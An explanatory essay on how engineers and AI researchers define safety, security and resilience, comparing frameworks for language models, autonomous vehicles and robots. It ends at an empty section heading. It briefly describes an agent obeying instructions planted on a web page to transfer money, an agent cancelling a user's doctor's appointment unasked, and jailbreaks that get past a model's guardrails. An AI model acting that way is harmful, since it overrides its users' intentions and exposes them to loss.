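# Safety, security and resilience in AI systems: what the terms mean for language models, autonomous vehicles and robots

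## What do safety, security and resilience mean in engineering?

Engineers try to build safety, security and resilience into machines, buildings, networks and software. A system is safe if it does not cause unacceptable harm to people, property or its surroundings. It is secure if it and its assets are protected against deliberate, unauthorised access, alteration or disruption. It is resilient if it can keep or regain needed functions after a disturbance, accidental or deliberate, and adapt to it.

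Engineers now apply the terms safety, security and resilience to AI systems, including language models, autonomous vehicles and robots, which differ enough to make a comparison useful. A language model is a neural network that, after training on a very large amount of text, produces text by predicting what comes next. The name also covers products built on these networks, such as chat assistants. An autonomous vehicle is a car, truck or bus driven by software, which uses cameras and other sensors to follow the road and traffic. Most drive themselves only in the conditions they were designed for. A robot is a machine that senses its surroundings and moves through them or handles objects in them, such as a factory welding arm or a walking machine.

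In language models, a hallucination is a false or unsupported statement that the model presents as fact. Prompt injection is an attack that places instructions in material a model reads, such as a web page or an email, so that the model follows them. Data poisoning means planting material in training data to change how the trained model behaves. Whether each is a matter of safety, security or resilience depends on how those terms are defined, and engineers disagreed about the definitions long before language models existed.

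### Faults, errors and failures

In *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (2004), Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues tried to give specialists in reliable computing and computer security a single vocabulary. In their vocabulary, a system's service is its behaviour as its users perceive it. A failure is an event in which the service departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, and a fault is the cause of an error.

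If a programmer types a factory robot's speed limit in the wrong unit, the mistyped limit is a fault. It can lie dormant for years if no job uses it. When a job does, the controller computes a wrong speed and holds it in memory, which is an error. If another check overwrites that speed before the arm moves, the error has no further effect, and many errors end this way unnoticed. If the arm swings too fast, the robot has failed. The robot's failure is a new fault for the production line around it, and can start the same sequence one level up.

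Avižienis and colleagues judge whether service is correct by what the system is for, because the written specification can be wrong. A product may meet its specification and still fail its users, who may recognise the failure only from its consequences and may dispute whether it was one. This matters for software whose purpose nobody can write down in full.

Faults can also come from outside the system, from sources such as cosmic rays, a noisy power supply or an intruder. An external fault usually harms the system through a vulnerability, which is an internal fault that makes the harm possible. For example, a program might not check whether incoming data fits the memory set aside for it. The programmer meant no harm, so the missing check is an internal, non-malicious fault. An intruder who sends a script to exploit it introduces an external, malicious fault, called an attack in this vocabulary.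 A vulnerability can also be deliberate, as when designers leave out a protection to save money or make the product easier to use.

The same structure applies when there is no attacker. Avižienis and colleagues compare an intrusion to a physical disturbance that gets in because shielding is missing. They classify faults by eight two-way distinctions, including whether the fault arises during development or use, inside or outside the system, and with or without a malicious objective. Of the 256 possible combinations, they consider 31 likely, and only six of those are malicious. An attack and an accident can therefore produce the same error and failure, so an engineer who looks only at the failure may be unable to tell which happened.

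The same paper defines the properties. Availability is readiness for correct service, and reliability is continuity of correct service. Safety is the "absence of catastrophic consequences on the user(s) and the environment". Integrity is the absence of improper alterations to the system, and confidentiality is the absence of unauthorised disclosure of information. Security is a composite of confidentiality, integrity and availability. A system is secure when it has all three at the same time, with availability limited to authorised actions and "improper" in the definition of integrity taken to mean "unauthorised".

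Under this definition of safety, a crash that injures people is a loss of safety whether a worn brake or a hacker caused it. "Catastrophic" here means harm that is orders of magnitude greater than the benefit of the service, though most safety engineers would also count a crushed finger. Under the definition of security, an outsider copying a file without permission is a failure even if it harms nobody. A system can therefore be secure but dangerous, like a car with badly designed brakes, or insecure without endangering anyone's life, like a weather app that leaks its users' passwords.

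Reliability is different from safety. A car that won't start on a driveway is unreliable but safe. Designers often use this difference by making a system stop when something goes wrong, and Avižienis and colleagues call a system fail-safe when its failures are, to an acceptable extent, all minor. Stopping makes the system less available, and they list availability among the attributes that conflict with safety. For example, a train that halts at every doubtful signal harms few passengers but often arrives late.

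Integrity is harder to define than the short definition suggests. The chapter *Integrity* objects to that definition using the "go to fail" bug, which became known in February 2014 and had reached users in an Apple software update. The update came from the proper supplier through the proper channel, so nobody had altered the system without authority, yet an essential function stopped working. The objection is strongest within security, where "improper" means "unauthorised"; on a broader reading, a defective update could count as a loss of integrity. In *ISO 25010*, the international standard for software quality, integrity covers protection of data and system state against both malicious action and computer error. Engineers have therefore not agreed to exclude accidents even from the definition of security.

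### Where safety ends and security begins

Safety and security developed as separate fields. *The Coupling of Safety and Security*, by Bieder and Pettersen Gould, describes safety as a long-established concern in industries such as energy, chemicals and transport, while security mostly meant protecting the state against foreign threats until the end of the Cold War. Paul (2015), in *On The Meaning Of Security For Safety (S4S)*, observes that safety engineers traditionally left malicious behaviour out of their analyses, and names the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the Stuxnet computer worm among the events that changed this. A technical note from Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, SEI (2003), found that specialists in safety, security and survivability used different terminologies and had too little contact with one another.

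Many languages use the same word for safety and security. *Safety Versus Security*, by Clements, StJohn-Green and mitcdh, describes a presentation on nuclear security for senior managers of nuclear facilities, written in English and translated into Spanish. At the rehearsal, somebody noticed that *seguridad* means both safety and security, so managers with a background in safety could have missed the whole purpose of the talk. The paper also warns that a manager might, for example, turn down a new security budget because *seguridad* already has one.

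English has separate words for safety and security, but its speakers still disagree about the boundary between them. In a 1992 article on the meaning of the two terms, Burns, McDermid and Dobson distinguished them by how the harm is caused and by its degree. A failure in a safety-critical system causes harm directly, as when a radiotherapy machine gives an overdose, while a failure in a security-critical system enables someone else to cause harm, as when a password is stolen and later used. The harms also differ in degree, since an injury is outright harm, whereas a leaked business plan mainly leaves a firm worse off relative to its competitors.

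Karanikas (2018), in *Revisiting the Relationship Between Safety and Security*, reads the 1992 article more simply, as a distinction between intended and unintended consequences. The two readings usually agree, but they can classify the same event differently. If a clerk publishes a list of home addresses by mistake and a burglar finds it, the publication is a security failure by causal structure, because it equipped somebody else to do harm, even though the clerk intended none.

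The most common way to distinguish security from safety is by intention. Jore (2017), in *The Conceptual and Scientific Demarcation of Security in Contrast to Safety*, finds this insufficient because intentional acts also play a part in safety research. A worker who removes a guard from a machine to finish a job sooner acts intentionally, but doesn't intend the accident that follows. Jore therefore separates the fields by whether the cause was malicious. Karanikas similarly asks whether somebody intended the outcome, not just the action. He points to Germanwings flight 9525, which the co-pilot crashed deliberately but investigators handled as a safety event. On Jore's criterion, it belongs to security. If safety means the absence of catastrophic consequences, the crash was also a loss of safety, so it belongs to both fields.

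Blokland and Reniers (2020), in *The Concepts of Risk, Safety, and Security*, build that overlap into their definitions. They define safety as a condition in which negative effects on people's objectives are unlikely, and security as the part of safety that concerns intentional negative effects. They picture objectives as arrows and say two parties are in conflict when their arrows point more than 90 degrees apart. The arrows are only illustrative, since the paper offers no way to measure the angle, but they lead to a useful distinction between accidents and attacks. Accidents repeat, so engineers can collect statistics on them, but opponents keep inventing new methods, so game theory is a better tool against them than past frequencies.

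Clements and colleagues give the example of a nuclear plant with several cooling pumps, so that one can take over from another. If two pumps each have a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing on demand, and fail independently, the chance that both fail is one in a million. An attacker who reaches both pumps through the same control software can stop them together, so that estimate no longer applies. Whether the cause is accidental or deliberate affects how an engineer should estimate the risk, even when the consequence is the same overheated reactor.

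*The SEMA referential framework* (Piètre-Cambacédès and Chaudet, 2010) reviews existing definitions of safety and security and identifies assumptions that their users had left unstated. Its framework, SEMA (System, Environment, Malicious, Accidental), classifies harm by whether the cause is malicious or accidental, and by whether the harm runs from the system to its environment or from the environment to the system. Bieder and Pettersen Gould also describe refinements that add harm from a system to itself. The resulting grid has six cells, shown here with an example in each.

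| Direction of harm | Accidental cause | Malicious cause |
|---|---|---|
| System to environment | A pump breaks and a reactor leaks | A saboteur makes a reactor leak |
| Environment to system | A storm brings down a power line | An intruder shuts down a substation |
| Within the system | A worn bearing wrecks its own engine | An administrator wipes the network he runs |

In its simplest form, SEMA puts safety at the top left of this grid and security in the middle of the right-hand column. Clements and colleagues quote a slogan that makes the same distinction: for safety the system must not harm the world, and for security the world must not harm the system. They warn against treating the two as mirror images. The grid shows the problem, because the slogan has no clear place for the saboteur at the reactor or for the storm.

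Piètre-Cambacédès and Chaudet mapped the definitions used in the power grid, nuclear power generation, and telecommunications and data networks, and found inconsistencies and overlaps. Each profession probably defined its terms around the danger that concerned it most. In nuclear power, that danger is a release of radiation, whatever the cause. *A comparative approach to nuclear safety and nuclear security* (2009), from the French nuclear safety institute IRSN, accordingly describes safety and security as dealing with similar risks that have different causes, with the shared purpose of protecting people and the environment. Nuclear engineers therefore distinguish the two terms by cause. Grid engineers worry most about blackouts, and they call a grid secure when it can lose a line or a generator and keep supplying its customers, whether the loss was caused by a fallen tree or a saboteur. Telecommunications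 engineers mostly use "security" to mean keeping intruders out of data and equipment.

The same thing happens within a single language. Techniques de l'Ingénieur's *Glossary*, a French engineering reference, reserves *sûreté* for protection against terrorism and other malicious acts, except in the phrase for nuclear safety, where it means protection against accidents.

Karanikas objects that the line between system and environment is unstable. Two of Indira Gandhi's bodyguards killed her in 1984, so a security threat can come from inside the system. The Fukushima disaster of 2011 began outside the plant and then caused vast harm outside it. Both objections are fair against the simple form of SEMA. They are weaker against the full grid, provided that an engineer uses it to classify single steps rather than whole events. At Fukushima, the sea damaged the plant (environment to system) and the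 plant then contaminated the land (system to environment). These are two accidental steps in different rows of the grid, and the failure in the first became the fault that led to the second.

### What resilience adds

Resilience requires a system to get back to work after something has gone wrong, which safety and security, as Avižienis and colleagues define them, do not. The word has many meanings, and *Four concepts for resilience* (Woods, 2015), which calls the idea "hyper-popular", sorts them into four groups. An electricity network exposed to storms can illustrate all four. Rebound is the return to normal working, which happens when crews put the fallen lines back up. Robustness is resistance to disturbances that the designers foresaw, so that poles stay standing in the winds they were chosen to withstand. Graceful extensibility is the ability to stretch when a surprise goes beyond what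 anyone planned for, as when operators borrow mobile generators and supply a hospital by an improvised route. Sustained adaptability is the ability to keep adapting over years as the weather, the customers and the equipment change.

The online summary *The Four Concepts Of Resilience* contrasts graceful degradation, in which a system loses its functions in an orderly way that limits the damage of a breakdown, with graceful extensibility, in which it gains an ability it did not have before. Woods (2018) argues in *Resilience as Graceful Extensibility to Overcome Brittleness* that resilience engineering is about this kind of adaptive capacity, which is distinct from rebound and robustness. The opposite of this capacity is brittleness, the tendency of a system to work well up to its limits and then collapse quickly.

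Increasing one kind of resilience can reduce another. The Energy Academic Group's *Practical Applications of Woods' Four Resilience Concepts* gives the example of power poles. Composite poles are more robust than wooden ones, so fewer break, but they cost more and make rebound (recovery after a break) more difficult. It therefore helps to reserve "robustness" for the ability to keep performing under varied or disturbed conditions, which does not imply an ability to recover.

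Reliability and resilience also differ, although both concern continued service. A warehouse robot that runs for a thousand hours and then stands idle for a week, waiting for a technician, is more reliable than one that stops every day and restarts itself within a minute. The second robot is more resilient because it recovers faster, and it is available more of the time. A long record without interruptions may mean that nothing has disturbed the machine yet.

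Institutional definitions of resilience include more than recovery. The glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines *cyber resiliency* as the ability of a system that depends on computers to "anticipate, withstand, recover from, and adapt to" problems ranging from difficult operating conditions to a break-in by an attacker. Withstanding is close to robustness, and anticipating happens before there is anything to recover from. *The four cornerstones of resilience engineering* likewise gives a working definition in which a resilient system adjusts before, during or after a disturbance. These definitions are broader than the everyday sense of the word, with good reason, because recovery can depend on earlier preparation. For example, a damaged file can be restored from a backup only if someone made the backup beforehand. Engineers judge this preparation by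 how well the system functions once the disturbance has arrived.

With definitions this broad, resilience begins to overlap with security. Jore defines security as the ability to prepare for, adapt to, withstand and recover from dangers caused by deliberate, malicious acts. NIST's definition of resilience uses nearly the same verbs but covers bad conditions of every kind. NIST's handbook on the subject, *Developing Cyber-Resilient Systems* (Ross, Pillitteri and colleagues, 2021), still lists safety, security, reliability and resilience as separate attributes of a trustworthy system. The distinction is useful because an organisation can be good at keeping intruders out but poor at restoring its files once one gets in.

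### A locked fire door in a power cut

An electrically locked fire door in an office building normally keeps strangers out and unlocks when the fire alarm sounds. In the vocabulary of Avižienis and colleagues, a power cut is an external fault, and the building's dependence on a single power supply is the vulnerability that allows the cut to affect the lock. The designer must decide in advance what the lock does without power.

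If a door unlocks when its lock fails, people inside can escape from a fire. *ISO 25010* calls this fail safe, the degree to which a product automatically reverts to a safe condition after a failure. But an unlocked door also lets anybody in. A door that stays locked keeps intruders out but may trap people inside. Designers have to decide which loss is worse before they can choose the correct setting, and where lives are at stake they normally choose to unlock the door.

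A backup battery postpones the choice for a few hours by keeping the lock working as it did before the power cut, closed to strangers and ready to release at the alarm. The battery therefore adds resilience, mainly of the kind Woods calls robustness. If the power cut outlasts the battery, the choice returns. A guard whom the manager then posts at the unlocked door is a small case of graceful extensibility, and a lock that resets itself when the power returns is a case of rebound. For escape alone, a mechanical bar that opens the door from the inside at any time is better than all of these, because people can get out without relying on the lock that keeps strangers out.

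A storm and a burglar can both cut the power to the lock, with the same effect on it. But a burglar who knows that the door unlocks without power has a reason to cut the cable, and can choose a night when the building is empty. A designer will add a battery to guard against storms, and will move the cable out of reach as well if they also expect burglars.

The example suggests a way to use the three words. Safety concerns a consequence, whether unacceptable harm comes to people, property or surroundings. Security concerns a kind of cause, someone acting deliberately and without authority. Resilience refers to what happens after a disturbance. This scheme fits security least well, since confidentiality, integrity and availability are also things that a system can lose, and a computer error can destroy the last two without any attacker. It also conflicts with the usage of those who, like Jore,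 reserve safety for harm without malice. Its advantage is that one event can involve all three. A burglar who cuts the cable is attacking the system, which is a matter of security. If the door stays shut and a cleaner cannot get out of a fire, safety has failed as well. Resilience concerns whether the battery takes over and whether the lock works again by morning.

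## How have the three words been defined for AI systems?

Researchers first used "AI safety" mainly for the dangers of machines that nobody had yet built. In *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025) trace this early concern, prominent from the mid-2000s, to artificial general intelligence, a hypothetical AI with abilities as broad as a person's. Safety meant protecting humanity from such a system by keeping it under human control and its goals in line with human values. The danger came from the system itself, and human attackers had little part in it.

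*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei et al., 2016) brought the term "safety" closer to its meaning in ordinary engineering. The paper is about accidents in machine learning, in which software learns from examples or experience. One problem it describes is side effects, as when a cleaning robot knocks over a vase because that is the quickest way across the room. Others are how a machine can try new actions without doing damage while it learns, and how people can supervise it when they can't check everything it does. The paper treats security as a separate but closely related field.

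Later authors drew the line between safety and security in different places. *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (Qi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) cites a 2021 paper by Hendrycks and colleagues that places many attacks on AI under safety, and the security specialist Joseph Thacker, who in 2023 made safety a part of security. Others wanted to separate both from alignment, the effort to make an AI system's behaviour match what people intend.

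The International AI Safety Report, a review of the science that governments commissioned at the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England, uses "safety" most broadly. Lin and colleagues note that in the 2025 edition, safety included preventing AI from "being used for nefarious purposes". *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) keeps this use and divides the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Malicious use includes fraud, manipulation, cyberattacks and help with biological or chemical weapons. Malfunctions include false statements, faulty code and a possible loss of human control. Systemic risks, such as effects on jobs, come from the wide use of AI across society.

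The 2026 edition is narrower than its predecessor in a different respect, because Bengio and colleagues confine it to "emerging risks" at the frontier of what AI can do and leave bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects to other bodies. They therefore treat fraud committed with a chatbot as a central case of AI safety, while a chatbot that reveals a customer's address is mostly outside their scope. Their usage agrees with a definition of safety that covers unacceptable harm whatever its cause, but conflicts with that of engineers who reserve the word for accidents.

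### Dividing by intention or by what needs protection

Lin and colleagues want to return to the narrower practice. They define AI safety as not causing unintended harm to people, surroundings or institutions, even when a system's inputs, goals, training data or conditions of use are uncertain. They define AI security as remaining resilient against intentional attacks on a system's data, algorithms or operations, so that the system keeps its confidentiality, integrity and availability.

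They explain the difference with a message *m* that Alice sends to Bob over a noisy line. Alice can attach a checksum, S = CRC(*m*), a short number that anyone can compute from the message. Bob computes the checksum of the message he receives, and if it differs from S, he knows that noise has damaged something. A checksum does not help against Eve, who alters the message on purpose and can compute a matching checksum for her version. Against Eve, Alice needs a message authentication code, S = MAC(*m*, *k*), which depends on a secret key *k* that only she and Bob have. The altered message may be the same in both cases, but the checksum comes from error detection and the authentication code from cryptography. Few people are expert in both fields, which is a good practical reason to base the distinction on intention.

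Lin and colleagues' definition of safety covers only unintended harm, but it is less clear whose intention counts. They call a hacker's takeover of an autonomous vehicle a security breach and the resulting crash a safety failure. The hacker may have intended the crash, so the example fits their definition only if "unintended" means unintended by the people who built or own the car.

Misuse is similarly hard to classify. Lin and colleagues divide it by intention, so a patient who relies on a chatbot's wrong medical advice has met a safety problem, while an attacker who gets past a chatbot's filters to obtain malicious code has created a security problem. Suppose someone who means harm asks a chatbot directly, without any trick, how to write a computer virus, and it answers. Lin and colleagues list this kind of deliberate misuse under security, but their definition of security requires an attack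 on the chatbot's data, algorithms or operations, and nobody has attacked them here. They also put avoiding "inherently harmful instructions" under safety, so the same answer can count as both a safety problem and a security problem.

Qi and colleagues first distinguish safety from security by what needs protection. In their account, safety typically means preventing a system from harming the world outside it, and security typically means protecting the system from malicious outsiders. This is the simple form of the SEMA framework, which they cite, applied to AI. They also distinguish risks without an adversary, which safety researchers have mostly studied, from risks with one, which security researchers have mostly studied. Because of these distinctions, safety work tends to reduce average losses, while security work tends to limit the worst an attacker can do. The distinctions also lead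 to differences in how governments regulate the two.

This approach makes the plain request for a virus easier to classify. The harm would fall on outsiders, so Qi and colleagues treat refusing inappropriate requests as part of alignment, which they count as a safety topic. If the user instead succeeds with a jailbreak (an input designed to make the model produce what its developer trained it to refuse), the guardrail has failed. They count that as a loss of integrity and therefore a security failure, though researchers dispute how much it matters when the resulting text is useless to a criminal.

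Qi and colleagues acknowledge that separating safety from security by whether there is an adversary leaves a grey area. Some people feed a chatbot hostile input out of curiosity or for fun, as in the paper's example of the failure of Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released in 2016. Such users are not attackers in the same sense as a criminal gang, but a developer who plans only for well-meaning customers will not be ready for them.

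### A government framework and two company frameworks

NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), a chapter of its voluntary framework for managing AI risks, includes safety and security in a list of seven items and does not try to divide all risks between them. The first three items are "valid and reliable", "safe", and "secure and resilient". The other four concern accountability, whether people can understand the system's outputs, privacy and fairness.

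NIST defines a safe system as one that does not, under defined conditions, lead to a state that endangers human life, health, property or the environment. The wording comes from an international technical specification, *ISO/IEC TS 5723* (2022). It does not mention intention, so a crash that an attacker causes can count as a loss of safety. But the definition is narrow in the harms it covers. A false statement that ruins someone's reputation does not endanger their life or directly endanger their property. NIST also adapts the description of an AI system in *ISO/IEC 22989* (2022), the international standard for AI concepts and terminology. NIST's definitions of reliability, accuracy and robustness come from *ISO/IEC TS 5723* or share its wording.

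The third item in the list covers both security and resilience. NIST calls an AI system secure if it maintains confidentiality, integrity and availability through mechanisms that protect against unauthorised access and use. A system is resilient if it can withstand unexpected adverse events or changes, or if it can keep its functions and degrade "safely and gracefully" when necessary. NIST names data poisoning and the theft of models or training data as common security concerns. It mentions misuse under resilience but does not mention hallucination in the chapter. The property closest to hallucination is accuracy, which NIST places under "valid and reliable".

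Companies that sell AI systems have written definitions too. The chip maker NVIDIA and the security firm Lakera AI published a set for agents, which are language models connected to tools that let them take actions as well as produce text. Their paper, *A Safety and Security Framework for Real-World Agentic Systems* (Ghosh, Simkin and colleagues, 2025), begins by distinguishing safety from security. Safety concerns undesirable behaviour that can harm users or organisations, such as harmful content, bias and hallucination. Security concerns adversarial threats and misuse, such as data theft, data poisoning and impersonation.

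A few paragraphs later, Ghosh and colleagues broaden safety to mean preventing unacceptable outcomes, whether their cause is accidental or adversarial, and security becomes part of it. One reason is that an agent reading a web page may obey instructions planted there to transfer money. The flaw is in how the agent handles untrusted text, and a standard severity score for software flaws can rate that component without accounting for the user's loss. Harm can also occur without an attacker, as when a user asks an agent to plan the day efficiently and it cancels a doctor's appointment. After connecting the two properties, Ghosh and colleagues say they will use the terms interchangeably, which removes the distinction they drew at the start.

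*Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (Chang, Saade and colleagues, 2025), from the networking equipment maker Cisco, defines AI security and AI safety as different kinds of thing. AI security is a discipline that ensures accountability and protects AI systems from unauthorised use, attacks on availability and loss of integrity. AI safety means helping to ensure that systems behave ethically, reliably, fairly, transparently and in line with human values. This definition does not mention harm. An assistant that is honest about its uncertainty but slow to explain its reasoning would fall short of it, though no safety engineer would call the assistant dangerous.

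Chang and colleagues also list 19 goals that an attacker may have, with the techniques that serve each, and 25 kinds of harmful content. Hallucination appears in both lists. The content list puts it under "Integrity Compromise", where integrity means something like truthfulness and public trust rather than freedom from unauthorised alteration. The list of attackers' goals puts it under harmful, misleading or inaccurate content, although most hallucinations are unintended.

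| Source | What separates safety from security | Hallucination | Data leakage | Poisoning | Misuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | Whether the harm is intended | Safety | Security | Security | Safety if unintended, security if deliberate |
| Qi and colleagues | What needs protection, and whether there is an adversary | Safety | Security | Security | Safety for refusing harmful requests, security for protecting the guardrail |
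| NIST | Separate items in a list of seven | Not named | Security | Security | Resilience |
| Ghosh and colleagues (NVIDIA) | Bad behaviour or attack, then safety as the umbrella | Safety | Security | Security | Security |
| Chang and colleagues (Cisco) | Good conduct or protection of the system | Harmful content, and also an attacker's goal | Attacker's goal, and also harmful content | Attacker's technique | Attacker's goal |

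The sources agree most about poisoning, which they all treat as an attack on the system. They agree least about misuse, in which a person uses a working model to attack somebody else. Misuse therefore combines the kind of malice that security specialists study with the kind of harm that safety specialists study.

### A convenient sorting and its faults

A newcomer might sort the main failures of language models more simply, with harmful advice under safety, data leakage under security, and recovery from hallucination or poisoning under resilience. This scheme is easy to remember, and each part is partly true.

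If a chatbot tells a patient to take twice the correct dose of a medicine, every definition above that mentions harm to people counts this as a safety problem, at least when nobody intended the error. The classification is less certain when a poisoner asks for a harmful dose, because Lin and colleagues call that a security problem.

Data leakage is a security matter in all five sources, but they mostly assume an attacker. Qi and colleagues, for example, describe attacks that extract passages of training data from a model word for word, and others that reveal whether a particular person's record was in the data. A chatbot may also recite a private telephone number to a user who asked an innocent question. This is still a loss of security under the classical definition of confidentiality, because the disclosure is unauthorized. Under a definition that requires an intentional attack, it would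 have to count as an accident instead, and as a safety matter if it harmed anybody.

The part about resilience has a different fault. Harmful advice and data leakage are failures, whereas recovery is something that a system or its operators do after a failure. Hallucination and poisoning also need a category, and the sources do not put them under resilience. Ghosh and colleagues, for instance, put hallucination under safety and poisoning under security. A developer who took the convenient sorting literally might assign both problems to the team responsible for recovery and leave nobody to prevent them.

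It is better to ask about each property separately. A hospital's assistant might give the doubled dose because someone planted false medical pages in its training data. Planting the pages is an attack, so preventing it is a security problem. The danger to the patient is a safety problem, and would be the same if the model had made up the dose. Resilience concerns whether the hospital notices the error, keeps giving correct doses another way and gets a reliable assistant back.

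### Resilient to what, and who recovers?

Resilience has the least settled meaning of the three words in AI. Lin and colleagues use "resilient" in their definition of security, where it means able to withstand attacks. They also list resilience as one of six areas of security research, so the word describes both security as a whole and one part of it. In the narrower sense, it means keeping operations going during an attack, much as a backup generator keeps a building running during a power cut. They also quote the 2025 International AI Safety Report, which defined security as being "resilient to technical interference", such as cyberattacks or leaks of a model's source code.

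NIST has a similar problem within a single passage. It first describes resilience as the ability to withstand adverse events, then as the ability to return to normal function after one. It calls security and resilience "related but distinct", and in the next sentence includes resilience in security. That inclusion is hard to accept for any system. A chatbot service that restarts quickly after a flood in its data centre is resilient, but the flood was not an attack, and the restart does not show that the service would keep out an intruder.

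Other researchers treat resilience as part of safety. *Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of a workshop that Rajeev Alur organised at the University of Pennsylvania, says that participants named robustness and resilience as key elements of safety with respect to adversaries. A system is safe in this sense if it is "resilient to adversarial perturbations", small changes to an input that an attacker chooses to cause a wrong output. An engineer would call that robustness. If an image classifier correctly identifies 99 of 100 altered road signs, that score measures how well it resists the alterations, but not how well the car copes after the classifier gets a sign wrong.

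The workshop's participants also found no single concise definition of safety. They observed that the word can mean the absence of hallucinations in a text generator and the avoidance of collisions in an autonomous aircraft. They agreed that the seriousness of a failure depends on where it happens. A robot that spills water in a laboratory does less harm than one that spills it in the home of a person who needs assistance.

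Some authors leave resilience out of their headings. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) organises its survey of agents around two pairs: safety with robustness, and privacy with system security. It still covers recovery, but among the safeguards, for example as hooks that let an operator roll back an agent's actions.

International reports now use "resilience" to describe societies rather than AI systems. The glossary by Bengio and colleagues defines it as the ability of "societal systems" to absorb, adapt to and recover from shocks and harms. They reason that safeguards will sometimes fail, so a society should also strengthen its critical infrastructure, develop tools that detect AI-generated content and prepare its institutions for new threats. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) likewise pairs resilience with incident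 response, and includes public education about scams and fake content. It notes that people learn to withstand disruptions by going through them, but that AI may offer few chances to practise. It describes managing the cyberthreats that followed Anthropic's AI model Mythos as one such chance.

These are reasonable aims, but they are separate from the resilience of the AI system itself. A town whose hospital goes back to paper records when its AI system fails is resilient, even if the AI system is not. Readers can therefore check a claim of resilience only if it specifies the disturbance and whether the model, the service built on it or the people who depend on it are supposed to recover. If an author means only that a model keeps working under attack, "robust" is clearer.

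### What depends on the words

Definitions affect which research gets funded. The US National Science Foundation (NSF) ran a programme called Safe Learning-Enabled Systems with the private funders Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures. Its call for proposals covered research on systems that are robust, reliable and resilient to rare, extreme risks, but excluded research on securing them against adversaries. The American defence research agency DARPA funded defences against adversaries through a programme named GARD. So a researcher with one method for making image classifiers more robust would have applied to NSF with examples about fog and to DARPA with examples about deliberate deception. *Science of Safe AI* describes a workshop that brought NSF's grant holders together with other researchers. Despite the exclusion in NSF's call, one of the workshop's four working groups dealt with attacks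 and defences.

The choice of words also affects what a developer examines. Qi, Huang and colleagues searched Meta's technical report on its Llama 2 language model and found "safety" 299 times and "security" five times, with none of those five in a discussion of attacks on AI. Word counts are crude evidence, since an author can discuss attacks under the heading of safety. Medical devices are a stronger example. American manufacturers already had to manage the risks of their devices, but the Food and Drug Administration issued guidance in 2014 to make sure they considered cybersecurity, and Congress required this by law in 2022.

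The same could happen with AI if researchers call for "AI safety" rules and mean security as well, without saying so. Officials from a field that separates the two may then write rules about accidents alone. Treaties carry a further risk because Chinese and Russian, like Spanish, use a single word for both. Qi, Huang and colleagues recount that in past talks about nuclear weapons, American officials often found it easier to share safety techniques than security techniques, which could reveal weaknesses in their own systems. They could share safety techniques in this way only where both sides distinguished them from security techniques.

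Governments have also changed the names of their institutes. Britain and the United States each set up an AI Safety Institute after interest in language models surged in 2023. The American institute is part of NIST, and people disagreed early on about its scope. At a meeting of a federal advisory committee, some speakers worried that the definition of AI safety was growing too broad, while others replied that nobody could achieve safety with a narrow definition.

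In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, presented the change as a focus on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and fraud. The government added that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Critics, including the Ada Lovelace Institute, a London research body, objected to the exclusion of bias. Their objection is strong under most of the definitions above, because a biased system can harm people without any attacker, and a body that takes "security" literally has no reason to look for such harm. But the institute's work is broader than its new name suggests. It provides the secretariat for the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, in which Bengio and colleagues cover malfunctions and loss of control as well as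 malicious use.

In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a name that includes neither "safety" nor "security". Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, complained that national security had been used as a pretext for censorship and regulation, and promised that the new centre would support innovation. The centre kept much of the institute's old work, including testing AI systems for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons.

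NIST's risk framework is changing for related reasons. In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. None of these deletions would by itself change what "safe", "secure" or "resilient" means in the framework, although removing "misinformation" would take away one of the few terms under which a reader might look for hallucination. NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023) now carries a notice that a revision is in progress, and the 2023 definitions stand until NIST issues it.

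## What does it take for a car, a robot or a language model to be safe?

Most definitions of safety involve harm, and cars, robots and language models cause it in different ways. A car or a robot harms people by hitting or crushing them, usually within seconds of a mistake and at a place that investigators can visit afterwards. A language model that only produces text does harm when someone believes its advice and acts on it, often much later and where the developer can't see it.

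A hazard is a state of a system that can lead to harm in some circumstances. Engineers try to find hazards before anyone uses the system. A robot arm moving at full speed while a person stands within its reach is a hazard, even if the arm doesn't hit them. Hazardous states are harder to identify in a chatbot because the danger can depend on who reads its output. A wrong medicine dose is dangerous if a parent relies on it to treat a sick child, but much less so if a pharmacist reads it and recognises the mistake.

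### The conditions a car is designed for

An automated vehicle's operational design domain is the set of roads, weather, speeds and other conditions its engineers designed it for. They can limit the hazards they have to deal with by restricting the domain. For example, a shuttle that operates only on a university campus does not need to be able to merge onto a motorway.

The ride-hailing company Uber set such limits for the vehicles it tested in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), a report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), describes them. Uber allowed the vehicles to drive themselves, day or night, at up to 45 mph on urban and rural roads, but not on highways, in heavy rain or in snow. The software enforced the geographical limit by engaging only on routes that Uber had already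 mapped, but the human operator had to judge the weather.

A car can get into danger by leaving its domain, for instance when fog comes down, but it can also fail inside the domain. A component can break, such as a camera that stops sending images. A second camera and a program that detects the loss can deal with that. The car can also misjudge its surroundings when every component works as specified. A spare camera is little help here, because the software may misinterpret its images in the same way. The car industry has a separate standard for each problem, *ISO 26262* for malfunctions and *ISO 21448* for what it calls the safety of the intended functionality.

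Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, distinguish component failures from system failures. In a system failure, parts that each meet their requirements interact in a way nobody anticipated. Bloomfield and Rushby also consider current machine-learning components unreliable enough to be a significant source of component failures.

### The collision in Tempe

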